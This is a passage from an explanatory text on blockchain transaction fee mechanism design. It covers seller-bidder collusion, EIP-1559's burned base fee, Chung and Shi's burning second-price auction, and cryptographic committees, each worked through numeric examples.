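A seller acting alone loses by asking more than 10. The pair does best by asking 14, because B can still take the item if A doesn't buy it. If the ally values the item at w, the pair should hold out for (20 + w)/2, the price that a seller who valued the item at w would choose. If B's value were 12, honest play would end at 12, but the pair would hold out for 16 and expect 14.

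The seller doesn't have to lie to anyone. When the seller tells A that a rival is still bidding, that is true. Only B misreports, and B would have no reason to do so without a share of the seller's gain.

Sealed envelopes don't prevent this either, because the pair doesn't need to see A's bid. If B's value is 12, B can commit to a bid of 16 in the two-round auction. With probability 0.2, A's value is above 16 and A pays 16. Otherwise B wins the item, which is worth 12 to B. The pair's expected total is 12.8, compared with 12 if B bids honestly.

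A seller with an ally resembles a seller who has a private cost of giving up the item. Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang (2025), in *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions*, show that when the seller has such a cost, no sealed-bid auction can credibly earn the maximum profit. Even the best first-price auction stops being credible, but an ascending auction can still earn that profit credibly. This works because the seller's cost is part of the profit the auction is meant to maximise, whereas an ally's value is not part of the revenue the seller promised to maximise. Green and Laffont observe that a designer who knows in advance who will collude can treat each group as one person. But the seller can ally with any bidder, and the designer does not know which.

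An auction can earn money while resisting both collusion among bidders and cheating by a seller acting alone. Suppose the rules publicly offer the item to A alone, at a price of 5 that the seller keeps. A has no reason to lie, the other bidders cannot affect the price, and the seller gains nothing from fake bids or from ignoring A's. The seller earns 5 whenever A's value is at least 5. The auction fails only when the seller and A collude. If A's value is positive but below 5, A can buy the item at 5 and the seller can secretly rebate enough of the price for both to gain.

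## Can burned payments or a cost on fake bids rescue the auction?

Chung and Shi's result that nothing ever sells depends on two conditions: there are more willing buyers than items, and losing bids are free. A seller with enough items for everyone can sell at a posted price if the protocol burns the whole payment, but the seller earns nothing. If a bidder or seller has to pay for inflating a losing bid, even a single-item auction can bring in revenue.

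### Burning with enough items for everyone

Suppose supply is unlimited, the price is 5, and the protocol burns every payment. A buys and gains 5, B buys and gains 3, and C declines. Like any posted price, this is strategy-proof.

Suppose the seller colludes with any group of bidders. The seller adds nothing to the group's total, because revenue is always zero. Each member who buys adds their value minus 5, and each fake bid that wins subtracts 5. Honest members already buy exactly when they gain from it, and excluding an outsider frees nothing that a member could use. The auction is therefore seller-proof and c-SCP for every c, as Roughgarden showed. If the protocol could not burn money, the zero-revenue theorem would allow only a price of zero.

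Burning only part of the price changes the official price but not what buyers actually pay. Suppose demand matches supply at a fee of 100, and the protocol burns only half of each fee. Sellers will then give private rebates to anyone who values a place at more than the burned half. Roughgarden expects the official fee to rise to 200, with 100 burned and the other 100 shared privately between sellers and users.

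A seller who earns nothing under the honest rules loses nothing by breaking them. Ganesh and colleagues describe a seller who publicly threatens to exclude every user who does not privately pay an extra $5. If even one user pays, the seller gains. Side-contract-proofness does not rule this out, because the payment moves money from user to seller without changing their joint utility. To prevent this, they propose a posted price with a burn tuned to the distribution of bidders' values.

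### How EIP-1559 sets the price

On a real blockchain supply is limited, so a burned posted price works only if it is high enough to prevent competition for space. EIP-1559 tries to keep it there. Ethereum measures the computing work in a transaction in units of *gas* (a simple transfer uses 21,000), and users pay a fee per unit. For each block:

1. The protocol computes the base fee from the previous block's base fee and size. Nothing in the current block can change it.
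2. Each user names a fee cap, which is the most they will pay per unit of gas, and a tip.
3. The seller chooses among the transactions whose cap is at least the base fee. Each one pays the base fee plus the tip, or the cap if that is lower.
4. The protocol burns the base fee, and the seller keeps the rest.

With a base fee of 100, a user with a tip of 10 and a cap of 105 pays 105, and the seller receives 5. Without tips, the seller would receive nothing and have no reason to include any transactions. When there is room for everyone, a tip that just covers the seller's cost is enough, and users can safely set their cap to their true value.

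The base fee then adjusts according to

new fee = old fee × (1 + ⅛ × (size − target) / target),

where the target is half of the largest size a block may have. A full block raises the fee by 12.5% and an empty one lowers it by 12.5%. The protocol has to use block size as its signal because the blockchain records only the transactions that got in. If every block were full, the protocol could not tell whether the fee was right or far too low.

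Suppose each block has room for one transaction, the base fee starts at 5, and bidders A, B and C, with values of 10, 8 and 3, arrive for every block. A and B are both willing to pay 5, so they compete through their tips. This is a first-price auction with a burned reserve of 5, and A's best tip depends on B's. The seller earns a worthwhile tip only because the auction is no longer strategy-proof.

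Each full block raises the base fee, from 5 to 5.63, 6.33, 7.12 and then 8.01. In the fifth block B drops out, so the competition ends and A needs only a token tip. But the fee keeps rising until it passes 10 and a block goes empty, and after that it hovers around A's value. Some blocks sell nothing even though A, B and C would all pay something for the space.

The base fee takes longer to adjust to a large jump in demand. It needs about 20 full blocks in a row, or roughly four minutes, to rise tenfold.

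When blocks fill, the tipless variant loses a different property, proof against collusion. It replaces users' tips with a fixed one that just covers the seller's cost, so a user states only a cap. Naming one's true value is then always the best bid, but users who badly want a place cannot tip more to get one. In Roughgarden's example, a block has room for two units of gas, and the total fee is 1 per unit. One user wants one unit and values it at 2, and another wants two units and values each at 1. The rules tell the seller to fill the block, so the second user gets in and gains nothing. If the seller includes the first user instead, that user gains 1, which the user and seller can share. The one-item version of this is the switching deal that defeats every posted price.

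### How often blocks fill

How much the fallback matters depends on how often users compete for space. Chung and colleagues found that 2.3% of blocks in early 2024 used more than 99.9% of the limit, which was then 30 million gas.

Since then, an upgrade in March 2024 has given the networks built on top of Ethereum a separate space for their data, and *Layer-2 Adoption and Ethereum Mainnet Congestion* (2025) finds that median fees fell sharply afterwards. The block limit then rose to 36 million gas in February 2025, 45 million in July and 60 million in November, according to *Transaction Costs and Speed in the Ethereum Ecosystem* (2026).

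*Boost+* (2026) comes closest to a newer count. It measured how full blocks were from January 2025 to June 2026. In every month the median block was between 45.0% and 48.4% full, and three quarters of blocks were less than 68% full. This is what EIP-1559 aims for, but it does not show how many blocks hit the limit. That share could have risen even if the median did not change, because block sizes have become more uneven. In 2024 the middle half of blocks spanned 6.6 million gas, or 22% of the limit. From November 2025 to March 2026 it spanned 18.3 million, or about 31%.

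Bidding stays simple when blocks have spare space. *More Meters or More Prices?* (2026) simulates a future Ethereum with a limit of 600 million gas and a separate fee and limit for data. Blocks hit the data limit 0.1% of the time when the data target is a quarter of that limit, and 59.2% of the time when the target is close to it. A designer can therefore make competition rare by leaving most of the space unused, but cannot remove it. This option isn't available in an auction with one item and several eager bidders, because there is no spare space.

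### Who gets the burned money

When the protocol destroys a coin, every remaining coin becomes slightly more valuable. Roughgarden compares this to a company buying back its own shares, since it amounts to a refund to everyone who holds the currency. The original proposal, *EIP 1559* (Buterin, Conner and colleagues, 2019), gave three reasons for burning the base fee. Burning stops miners from manipulating the fee to collect more from users, ensures that people can pay for transactions only in Ethereum's own currency, and offsets the new coins that the protocol issues.

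Holders gain little when fees are low. *Solving Spam, State Bloat, and Fee Volatility with a Single Parameter*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, reports that fee revenue collapsed after an upgrade in December 2025, though daily transactions reached a record of nearly 2.9 million in January 2026. It argues that capacity is growing faster than demand, so the base fee will stay close to zero unless the protocol sets a minimum.

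Sellers can accept zero revenue from the auction because the protocol also pays them a fixed reward for each block, which was 2 coins when Roughgarden wrote in 2020. The reward gives people a reason to run the auction without giving them a reason to cheat, but it does not prevent the switching deal.

The burned money can fund such a reward. In a variant that Roughgarden analyses, the protocol splits each block's base fees equally among the sellers of the next ℓ blocks. Each seller receives 1/ℓ of the base fees from the previous ℓ blocks, an amount already fixed when the seller's own turn comes. All of EIP-1559's single-block guarantees still hold, and sellers as a group receive everything that users pay.

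Burning the fees favours people who hold the currency, while paying them forward favours the sellers. With burning, the number of coins in circulation varies with demand, but the seller's pay stays about the same. With paying forward, the supply of coins is predictable, but the seller's pay varies, and so does the security of the network, which depends on how much it pays the people who run it.

If ℓ is small, paying forward also gives sellers a new reason to replace each other's blocks. For example, if ℓ is 1 and one block collects very high fees, the seller of the next block receives them all, so a third seller might try to replace that next block with a rival one and take the money. Roughgarden suggests a window of around 1,000 blocks, so that neighbouring blocks carry nearly the same reward.

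The guarantees also assume that the seller cares only about the current block. Burned money deters collusion only if it goes to someone outside the deal, and a seller who produces later blocks may get some of it back. Suppose the base fee is 100 and the seller expects to produce 30% of the blocks that will share it, so that 30 comes back on average. A user who values a place at 80 would lose 20 by paying the fee, but the seller would later gain 30, so together they are 10 better off if the user buys. The rebate deal therefore works again for any value between 70 and 100.

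### When an inflated bid costs something

So far we have assumed that a losing bid is free, but on Bitcoin it may win in a later block and cost its sender a fee. Chung and Shi model this risk with a number γ between 0 and 1. Suppose someone bids b for something worth v to them.

- If the bid wins at a price of p, their utility is v − p, as before.
- If the bid loses and b is higher than v, they lose γ·(b − v).

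A fake bid has a true value of zero, so a losing fake bid of b costs the cheat γ·b. Setting γ = 0 gives the original model. With γ = 1, a cheat expects the worst case, in which the losing bid later wins and pays its full amount. Chung and Shi describe the γ = 1 case as defending against "paranoid" cheats, who act only if they are sure to gain.

In the second-price auction with bids of 10, 8 and 3, the seller earned an extra 1.99 when B raised its bid from 8 to 9.99. With γ = 1, the raise costs B 1.99, so there is no profit to share. The seller could enter a fake bid of 9.99 instead, but this would cost 9.99 to earn the same 1.99. Colluding with B costs less because B really would pay 8. With γ = 1/2, the fake bid still loses money, but B's raise costs only about 1, so collusion is profitable again.

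A cost on fake bids invalidates the first step in the proof of zero revenue, which was that revenue must stay the same as long as a bidder keeps losing. If raising a losing bid by 1 costs γ, the raise can increase revenue by up to γ without making it profitable for the seller and bidder to collude.

### The solitary mechanism

With one item and γ = 1, the ordinary second-price auction meets every requirement. Chung and Shi call this version the *solitary mechanism*. The seller has to record only the two highest bids. The mechanism is c-SCP for every c.

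If the seller colludes with any group of bidders and a member wins, the payment stays inside the group, so the group's total payoff is at most that member's value. If an outsider wins, the price is the second-highest recorded bid. If a member with value w inflated that bid to b, the seller receives b and the member loses b − w, so the group's total is w. Honest play gives the group the highest value if the top bidder is a member and the second-highest value otherwise, so collusion cannot beat it.

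With bids of 10, 8 and 3, A wins the item, the seller earns 8, and nobody burns anything. The cost of inflated bids removes the whole conflict, but only when that cost is at its maximum.

### Adding a draw when γ is below 1

Suppose γ is 1/2 and the second-price auction gives the seller only half of the payment and burns the rest. If B raised the bid to 9.99, the seller would gain 0.995 and it would cost B 0.995, so that deal would no longer be profitable. But burning gives the seller and A a reason to lower the price. Under honest play, A pays 8 and the seller receives 4, so together they have 2 + 4 = 6. If the seller leaves out B and C, A pays nothing and together they have 10.

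A price cut of 1 saves the winner 1 and costs the seller only γ. To keep the saving from exceeding the seller's loss, the auction has to make A less likely to win. If each leading bidder wins with probability γ/c, a price cut of 1 saves each of them γ/c on average. A group with c bidders then saves at most γ in total, which is what the seller loses.

This is the idea behind Chung and Shi's *burning second-price auction*. The designer chooses

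- γ, the assumed cost of an inflated losing bid;
- c, the largest number of bidders in a deal that the auction must resist;
- k, the number of recorded bids that have a chance of winning;
- k′, the number of recorded bids that only set the price and the seller's revenue.

The number of winners is γk/c, rounded down, and k′ must be between 1 and that number, inclusive.

1. The seller records the k + k′ highest bids. Empty places count as bids of zero.
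2. The protocol draws the winners at random from the k highest bids.
3. Each winner pays the bid ranked k + 1, which is the highest of the bids that cannot win.
4. The seller receives γ times the sum of the k′ bids that cannot win, and the protocol burns the rest.

For γ = 1/2 and c = 1, the smallest version sells one item, with k = 2 and k′ = 1. If A, B and C bid their true values of 10, 8 and 3, A and B are equally likely to win. The winner pays 3, of which the seller receives 1.5 and the protocol burns 1.5. On average, A gains 3.5 and B gains 2.5.

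The table gives the joint utility of the colluders in four possible deals.

| Colluders | What they do | Honest play | Deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller and C | C bids 7 instead of 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Seller and A | Leave out C's bid | 5 | 5 |
| Seller and B | Leave out A's bid | 4 | 4 |
| Seller, A and B | Leave out C's bid | 7.5 | 9 |

C's higher bid raises the seller's revenue by 2, from 1.5 to 3.5, but costs C 2, which is half of the increase of 4. Without C's bid the price is zero, which saves A 1.5 on average and costs the seller 1.5. If the seller leaves out A's bid, B and C become the two candidates, and B still wins half the time but pays nothing. All three deals only break even.

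The last deal is profitable because A and B both save money, and the auction was built to resist deals with only one bidder. To resist deals with two bidders (c = 2), it would need k = 4, so that each of the top four bidders has a one-in-four chance of buying the item at the fifth-highest bid. With only A, B and C bidding, the fifth-highest bid is zero, so the seller would earn nothing. A quarter of the time, the draw would pick the empty fourth place and the item would go unsold.

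In general, selling one item takes about c/γ candidates and at least one more bidder to set a price above zero. With many bidders, this requirement reduces the seller's revenue only slightly. Suppose 99 bidders have values spread evenly between 0 and 20. With γ = 1/2 and c = 1, there are two candidates, and the third-highest value sets the price. That price is 19.4 on average, so the seller expects 9.7, compared with 19.6 in an ordinary second-price auction. With c = 5, there are ten candidates, the price falls to 17.8, and the seller expects 8.9. In both cases, most of the loss comes from the burned part of the payment.

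As γ approaches zero, the number of candidates grows without limit and the seller's share falls toward zero, as the original theorem requires. Chung and Shi don't know whether another auction could sell more or burn less for the same γ and c.

When γ and c are both 1, every candidate wins without a draw. Suppose there are four bids of 10, 8, 6 and 3, with k = 2 and k′ = 2. The top two bidders each pay 6, and the seller receives 6 + 3 = 9 of the 12. If the seller received all 12, the third bidder could raise the price by 1 at a cost of 1 and bring the seller 2 more. Under Chung and Shi's rule, the same move brings the seller only 1 more.

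### Why two winners need a lottery

The solitary mechanism uses no lottery and resists collusion by groups of any size, but it has only one winner. Chung and Shi prove that if an auction with limited supply and no lottery ever has two winners at once, it cannot be both strategy-proof and proof against deals between the seller and two bidders, even when γ is 1.

The proof first shows that all winners pay the same price and that anyone who bids above that price must win. The next step is to examine how fast the price can rise.

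Suppose two people win with very high bids and everyone else bids zero. Raise a third bid from zero to t. The seller's revenue rises by at most t, since otherwise the seller and the third bidder would profit from inflating that bid. The price rises by at most t/2, since otherwise the seller and the two winners would profit from leaving out the third bid. The winners would save more than t in total, while the seller would lose at most t. The third bid therefore rises at least twice as fast as the price, overtakes it, and wins. After that, raising it further changes nothing for the others.

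The same steps turn a fourth bidder into a winner, then a fifth, until there are more winners than items. With a single winner, as in a second-price auction, the price can rise as fast as the bid that sets it, because only one person benefits from a lower price.

The contradiction does not arise if supply is unlimited. Chung and Shi give an example with a posted price of 5. Everyone who bids at least 5 wins, and so does the highest bidder even with a lower bid. All winners pay 5 or the second-highest bid, whichever is lower. The seller receives one of these payments and the protocol burns the rest. With bids of 10, 8 and 3, A and B each pay 5, the seller keeps 5 and the other 5 is burned. For γ = 1, this auction resists deals of any size without a lottery. Here too, the seller can earn something only if some of the payments are burned.

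A lottery can be manipulated if its outcome is predictable. If the seller and A knew that the draw would pick the second-highest bid, A could bid 7.99 instead of 10 and win for certain. The lower bid would cost A nothing because it is below A's value. The protocol therefore has to make the draw unpredictable and hold it after the seller has fixed the list of bids. Cryptographers know how to produce such randomness among parties who do not trust each other, but it adds work to every block.

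### Why the block must record losing bids

In the one-item example, C's bid takes up a place in the block even though C can never win. Some blockchain developers object to this as a waste of scarce space.

Chung and Shi show that a cost on fake bids can rescue the auction only if the seller has to publish the losing bid that sets the price. Suppose the block may contain only winning bids. The seller can then privately work out what the rules would do if C had bid 7, and enter only the resulting winners. The bid of 7 is never published, so it cannot win in a later block and costs nothing. The original impossibility then returns, even with γ = 1 and a lottery, although with a lottery the proof also uses seller-proofness.

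### Is the cost real?

The designer cannot charge this cost directly, because it depends on the gap between a bid and the bidder's true value, which only the bidder knows. A fee on all losing bids would charge honest bidders too. The cost has to come from what happens to the bid later, and it can shrink or disappear in several ways.

**Bids can expire.** Chung and Shi note that on Ethereum and similar blockchains, a transaction may be able to specify the last block in which it is valid. An inflated bid that is valid for only one block cannot win in a later one, so γ is zero. They therefore limit their positive result to systems such as Bitcoin, where a bid stays open. In an ordinary auction of a painting, a losing bid normally lapses when the sale ends.

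**Bidders can sometimes cancel their bids.** According to Cyfrin, a blockchain security company, the usual method on Ethereum is to send oneself an empty payment with the same sequence number as the original transaction and a higher fee per unit of gas. Chung and Shi reply that this does not remove the cost, because a later seller may still include the original if it pays more. But cancelling can make the cost small, since a simple transfer uses 21,000 gas, about 2% of the gas used by a transaction that needs a million.

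An inflated bid that loses now may cost the bidder little or nothing if it wins later. Suppose B, who values the item at 8, bids 9.99, loses, and then wins in the next block at a price of 6. B has lost nothing by inflating the bid, and would be worse off only if the later price were between 8 and 9.99. With a fake bid, the seller loses whatever the bid pays, because no buyer with a real value is behind it. A single γ covers both cases, although deterring the deal with B matters more.

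**The same seller may run the next auction.** The cost depends on somebody else collecting the later fee. A seller who produces many of the blocks can leave the fake bid out of them, or include it and recover any part of the fee that the protocol does not burn.

Chung and Shi accept that nobody can calculate the cost of a fake bid exactly, since it depends on future bids and on the auction itself. They suggest estimating γ from past data and adjusting it over time. They argue that the exact figure matters less than it seems, because the auction designer can also use γ to choose between selling more and resisting collusion better.

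Overestimating the cost of a fake bid is the more serious error, because it can make collusion profitable. Underestimating it only makes the auction burn more than necessary. Suppose the designer sets γ to 1/2 in the one-item auction, but an inflated bid really costs only a fifth of the excess. If C raises its bid from 3 to 7.99, the seller earns about 2.5 more and C loses about 1, so together they gain about 1.5. A cautious designer would set γ low, and where bids can expire the only safe setting is zero, at which the auction sells nothing.

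## Can truthfulness in expectation, hidden bids or cryptography bring revenue back?

Strategy-proofness requires truthful bidding to be a bidder's best choice whatever the rivals bid. The weaker *Bayesian incentive compatibility* (BIC) requires this only on average, when rivals bid truthfully and their values come from a known distribution. Ganesh and colleagues kept strategy-proofness and relaxed only the conditions on the seller, so that they need to hold only on average. Relaxing the bidders' condition as well allows the first-price auction, which earns money, but a deal between the seller and one bidder still defeats it.

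### Truthful on average

Suppose the winner pays its own bid, two bidders have independent values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and one of them bids half its value. If the other has value v and bids b, it wins with probability 2b and expects to gain (v − b) × 2b. This is largest at b = v/2, so the best reply to a rival who bids half is to bid half as well. The higher of the two values averages 2/3 and the winner pays half its value, so the seller expects 1/3.

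The auction rules can include this halving. Bidders report their values, and the highest bidder wins and pays half the value they reported. Gafni and Yaish (2022), in *Discrete & Bayesian Transaction Fee Mechanisms*, call this the shading auction and prove that it is truthful on average, seller-proof and OCA-proof.

Suppose A's value is 0.8 and B's is 0.6. A wins and pays 0.4. As in an ordinary first-price auction, fake bids gain the seller nothing, and the whole group already has the most it can get from the item. But winners pay less than their values, so the seller and B can again profit together if the seller drops A's bid and sells to B. Their combined payoff rises from 0.4 to 0.6, so the auction is not 1-SCP.

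Hiding the bids does not prevent this deal. Suppose the seller and B know only that A's value lies between 0 and 1. Under honest play, B wins six times in ten, and each win is worth 0.6 to the pair. When B loses, A pays 0.4 on average. The pair's expected total is 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52. If B instead reports a value of 1, B always wins and the pair gets 0.6.

The shading auction also has a weakness that the ordinary first-price auction lacks. With n bidders, the equilibrium bid is (n − 1)/n of the bidder's value, which rises with n. If the rules count the bids and apply this formula, the seller can add a bid of zero to a two-bidder auction and raise the fraction from 1/2 to 2/3, so A pays 0.53 instead of 0.4. In an ordinary first-price auction, bidders do the calculation themselves before the seller sees their bids, so a late fake bid has no effect, though the seller could still try to make the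 auction look crowded beforehand. Gafni and Yaish therefore treat the shading auction as a way of analysing the first-price auction rather than as something to build, unless cryptography enforces its rules.

Gafni and Yaish prove that a first-price auction of one item to n bidders earns at least (n − 1)/n of the most any auction could earn, provided the distribution of bidders' values meets a standard regularity condition, as the uniform and exponential distributions do. With two bidders whose values are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, it earns 1/3 against a maximum of 5/12, which is 80% rather than the guaranteed 50%.

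The best auction earns the seller 5/12 in expectation by setting a reserve of 1/2. An OCA-proof auction has to burn its reserve, and burning a reserve of 1/2 cuts the seller's expected revenue to 1/24. Gafni and Yaish show that the first-price auction without a reserve earns the most among OCA-proof auctions that are truthful in expectation and sell to anyone above a reserve while there is room.

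*Maximizing Miner Revenue in Transaction Fee Mechanism Design* (Wu, Shi and Chung, 2023) describes a mechanism by Chen, Simchi-Levi, Zhao and Zhou that is truthful on average, resists deals between the seller and one bidder, earns revenue and works with a limited supply. It assumes that the only way to cheat is to misstate a value, so nobody can add a fake bid, stay away or leave out someone else's bid.

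Under this restriction nobody can add or remove a bid, so the half of the zero-revenue proof that compares auctions with different numbers of bidders no longer applies. Revenue can then be a positive constant. A fixed list of participants might suit a sale among registered firms, but Wu and colleagues call it unrealistic for the major blockchains, where anyone can join under any number of names.

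### Values in whole units

The zero-revenue proof also fails if nobody can value the item at slightly less than the price of winning. Suppose everyone values the item at either 0 or 1. The seller offers it at a price of 1, keeps the money, and picks a winner at random if several people accept.

- The auction is strategy-proof. A bidder with a value of 1 gains nothing either way, and a bidder with a value of 0 would lose 1 by buying.
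- It is seller-proof, because a winning fake bid only gives up a sale.
- No deal pays, whoever joins it. The seller and any group of bidders can have at most 1 between them, and they already have 1 whenever anyone is willing to buy.

The seller earns 1 whenever somebody values the item. Nobody has a value between 0 and 1, so the seller has no one to usefully offer a rebate to. The switching deal also fails, because a passed-over bidder would pay the item's full value and have no gain to share.

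With more possible values, the seller can still earn something from bidders with the highest value. If values are whole numbers from 0 to 10, the rules can set a price of 10, burn 9 and give the seller 1. The seller and a lone bidder with a value of 9 have no reason to collude, since a sale would leave them with a joint gain of 9 − 9 = 0. But the item sells only to bidders who value it at exactly 10, and the seller gets only the gap between the two highest possible values, so revenue shrinks as the steps between values get smaller.

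Gafni and Yaish prove that if whole-number values have no upper limit, a strategy-proof, 1-SCP auction without a lottery needs an unlimited supply. The proof for one item is roughly this. Resistance to deals forces the auction to sell to the highest bidder and burn a fixed amount r. Suppose one person bids r + 100 and another bids 0. The winner pays r or r + 1. If the second person bids r + 50 instead, they still lose, but the winner pays about 50 more, which the seller and the second person can share. In the example with a top value of 10, r is 9 and nobody can bid more than 1 above it, so this deal is not possible.

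With unlimited supply, the seller can charge everyone one unit and keep it. Gafni and Yaish call this the "good toy auction" and show that it is strategy-proof, seller-proof and proof against deals of any size. They also show that strategy-proofness and 1-SCP limit the revenue of any auction without a lottery to five units per buyer, or to one unit per buyer if each buyer's payment and burn depend only on that buyer's own bid.

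On a real blockchain, one unit is the smallest denomination of the currency. Ethereum's is the wei, a billionth of a billionth of a coin, so this revenue is negligible. Gafni and Yaish suggest studying larger steps, but requiring larger steps between bids would not put larger steps between people's values. If bids had to be multiples of 5, someone who valued a place at 4 would bid 0, and the seller could again offer them a rebate to bid 5.

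### A committee in place of the seller

*What Can Cryptography Do For Decentralized Mechanism Design?* (Shi, Chung and Wu, 2022) replaces the single seller with a committee that calculates the result jointly. The committee uses multi-party computation, which lets a group compute something from secret inputs while learning only the output. In a simple version with three members, a bidder splits a bid of 8 into random numbers that add up to it, such as 41, −60 and 27, and sends one to each member. The members calculate with these numbers and reveal only who won, what the winner paid and what the committee earned.

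The committee divides the revenue among its members. If most of them are honest, the calculation always finishes. A dishonest majority can stop it, but then there is no sale and nobody earns anything.

Unlike an ordinary blockchain seller, a cheating committee member has to choose their strategy before seeing the other bids and cannot leave anyone's bid out. They can still enter fake bids and make deals with bidders. Wu and colleagues point out that Ethereum's developers are working on "encrypted mempools", which hide pending transactions in a similar way, though nobody had yet proved that these designs provide everything the model assumes.

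The committee does not bring back revenue, because the deals that force revenue to zero do not require the seller to drop bids. Even a small share of the revenue can make such a deal profitable. Suppose the price is 5, the committee keeps it, and one member receives 1% of the proceeds, or 0.05 per sale. A lone bidder with a value of 4.97 loses 0.03 by buying, but the member gains 0.05, so together they gain 0.02. Shi and colleagues prove that revenue must be zero even if all the conditions need to hold only on average.

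The committee can sell the item. Shi and colleagues post a price, say 5, draw the winner at random from everyone who bids at least that much, and burn the payment. Because there is no revenue to share and a committee member cannot drop A's bid, the member has nothing to offer B, even if both see every bid in advance. The committee's enforcement of the rules provides this protection, so the bids need not be secret.

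The protection fails when two bidders collude, because B can still agree to stay away so that A always wins, which raises their combined average gain from 4 to 5. In the committee model, a rival's bid can be removed only if the rival agrees to stay away.

Shi and colleagues prove that no other rules avoid this problem. Since the committee earns nothing, two colluding bidders must be unable to gain from each other's lies. By Goldberg and Hartline's argument, one bidder's average utility then cannot depend on another's bid. It also cannot depend on whether the other bidder takes part, so a bidder expects the same utility alone as among many. With enough bidders, at least one has almost no chance of winning the item and expects almost no utility, so a lone bidder must expect none. Zhang and colleagues restate this limit and respond by asking for a different kind of protection from collusion.

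### Tolerating small gains

Perhaps people would not bother to cheat for a very small gain. An auction is *ε-incentive-compatible* if no bidder, seller or colluding group can gain more than ε by departing from the rules. This tolerance directly allows some revenue. For example, if the price is 5, the protocol can burn 4.9 and give the committee 0.1. A deal with a single bidder then gains at most 0.1.

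A lottery earns the seller more for the same tolerance. With a lone bidder again, a bid of b wins with probability b/10, and the bidder pays b/2 on winning. The seller receives a fixed 0.5 from the payment if the winning bid is at least 1, and the rest is burned. The most profitable deal is for a bidder whose value is just under 1 to bid 1.5. This lowers the bidder's expected gain by 0.0125 and raises the seller's expected revenue by 0.075, so together they gain 0.0625. A tolerance of 0.0625 therefore lets the seller earn 0.5 from a winning bidder, which is eight times the tolerance. Shi and colleagues call this the proportional auction. With an unlimited supply, it also works for many bidders, each with a separate draw.

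The upper limit on revenue comes from the proof that divides the range of bids into ever finer steps. With a tolerance of ε, each step can add another ε, so finer steps eventually stop helping. For a lone bidder with a value of 10 and L steps, revenue is at most

10/L + εL.

If ε is 0.1, the best choice is L = 10 and the limit on revenue is 2. If ε is 0.001, the best choice is L = 100 and the limit is 0.2. Cutting the tolerance by a factor of 100 cuts the limit only by a factor of 10, so revenue can be of order √ε rather than ε. By the same formula, if all values rise a hundredfold and the tolerance stays the same, the limit rises only tenfold.

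With n bidders and a seller who keeps all the revenue, the general limit on revenue is 2n(ε + C√ε), where C is the average square root of a bidder's value. When supply is unlimited, the proportional auction's revenue is within a constant factor of this limit for some distributions of values.

With one item and an ordinary seller who can drop bids, the limit is much lower. Shi and colleagues show that if the highest bid is M, the seller earns at most

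12ε·log₂(M/ε + 1) + 2ε.

With ε = 0.001, this limit is about 0.16 when M is 10 and 0.24 when M is 1,000. The bidders' gains have a similar limit. If values have no upper limit, the item cannot sell, however large the tolerance is.

The committee removes this last obstacle. Its auction can tolerate several colluding bidders if the draw includes blank entries, so that one person's withdrawal hardly changes anyone else's chances. Suppose values go up to 10, the tolerance is 0.1 and the auction has to withstand deals with two bidders. The rules of Shi and colleagues then require at least 40 entries in the draw. If only A and B want the item, each has a 1 in 40 chance of winning it, and B's withdrawal doesn't change A's chance. If 40 or more people want the item, it always sells. The committee still earns only 0.025 per sale, so this version restores trade but very little revenue.

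### Counting on honest bidders

The zero-revenue proofs lower the bids to zero, or remove bidders, until no bidder is left to pay the seller. Wu and colleagues stop this process partway by assuming that at least h honest people will bid and that the designer knows h in advance. The honest bidders' values are drawn independently from a known distribution, while the colluders can have any values. A committee computes the result, so the colluders cannot see the honest bids.

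One honest bidder is enough to bring back some revenue. Suppose supply is unlimited and values are spread evenly between 0 and 20. The price is the median value, 10, and everyone willing to pay it buys. The committee receives 10 if the number of buyers is odd and nothing if it is even, and the protocol burns the rest of the payments.

The honest bidder buys with probability 1/2, so the number of buyers is equally likely to be odd or even whatever the colluders do. The committee's expected revenue is therefore 5, and the colluders cannot raise it. When the number of buyers is odd, at least one buyer pays 10, which covers the committee's share.

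The rule carries over to a single item if the auction draws the winner at random from those willing to pay 10. The committee still expects 5, and a single colluding bidder can neither raise that amount nor gain by lying. So a single-item auction can be strategy-proof, earn money, and, on average, resist collusion between the committee and one bidder, as long as at least one honest bidder outside the deal is sure to bid and nobody can see that bid.

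When supply is unlimited, the *threshold-based mechanism* earns more as the number of buyers grows, unlike the odd-or-even rule. Everyone who bids at least the median m buys at price m. If there are at least h/4 buyers, the committee receives m × h/4, and otherwise it receives nothing. About half of the honest bidders will buy, so the number of buyers almost always reaches the threshold without the colluders' help. A lie or a fake bid can therefore change the committee's revenue only when unusually few honest people buy.

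The table shows this calculation for the same values, with a median of 10. The last column gives the limit Wu and colleagues prove for any auction that meets the conditions exactly.

| Honest bidders (h) | Committee receives | Chance that honest buyers fall short | Most that cheating can gain | Limit on average revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 1 in 16 | 0.63 | 40 |
| 16 | 40 | 1 in 94 | 0.43 | 160 |
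| 100 | 250 | 1 in 11 million | 0.00002 | 1,000 |

With four honest bidders, the committee receives 10 if anyone buys. Suppose a colluding bidder values a place at 9.9. The bidder loses 0.1 by buying at 10, but one time in 16 no one else buys, and the purchase brings the committee 10 it would otherwise have missed. The bidder and the committee together gain about 0.53 on average. With 100 honest bidders, they could gain almost nothing.

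The limit in the last column is h times the average value. As in the earlier proofs, removing one bidder cannot change the average revenue, but here the argument stops when only h bidders remain. Those bidders cannot pay more than their values, which average 10 each, so the limit does not grow with the number of bidders. In this example, the threshold-based mechanism reaches a quarter of the limit.

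The mechanism leaves a small gain from cheating. Wu and colleagues remove it with a second mechanism that adjusts the committee's pay for each possible number of buyers, so that the average pay is exactly the same whatever the colluders do. Their proof works only if the colluders control very few bids, such as two when there are 10,000 honest bidders. Wu and colleagues do not know whether this restriction is necessary.

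They prove that when supply is limited and two bidders can collude, no auction can meet the conditions exactly and still leave bidders any gain when more than h people bid. Tolerating a small gain from cheating and adding blank entries to the draw avoids this too. For example, with one item, 160 honest bidders and a tolerance of 0.8, the item sells at 10, and the committee keeps the full 10 whenever at least 40 people are willing to pay that price, which is nearly always.

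This revenue falls back to zero if colluders can see the honest bids, however many honest bidders there are. In the odd-or-even auction, for example, they could wait for an even number of buyers and then have a partner with a value of 9.9 buy as well. The partner would lose 0.1 and the committee would earn 10.

The designer also needs to know a minimum *number* of honest bidders. Wu and colleagues show that if only half of all bids are known to be honest, revenue stays below a fixed amount however many people bid. They argue that the auction supports their assumption by giving people no reason to be dishonest. However, its rules cannot ensure that enough people take part.

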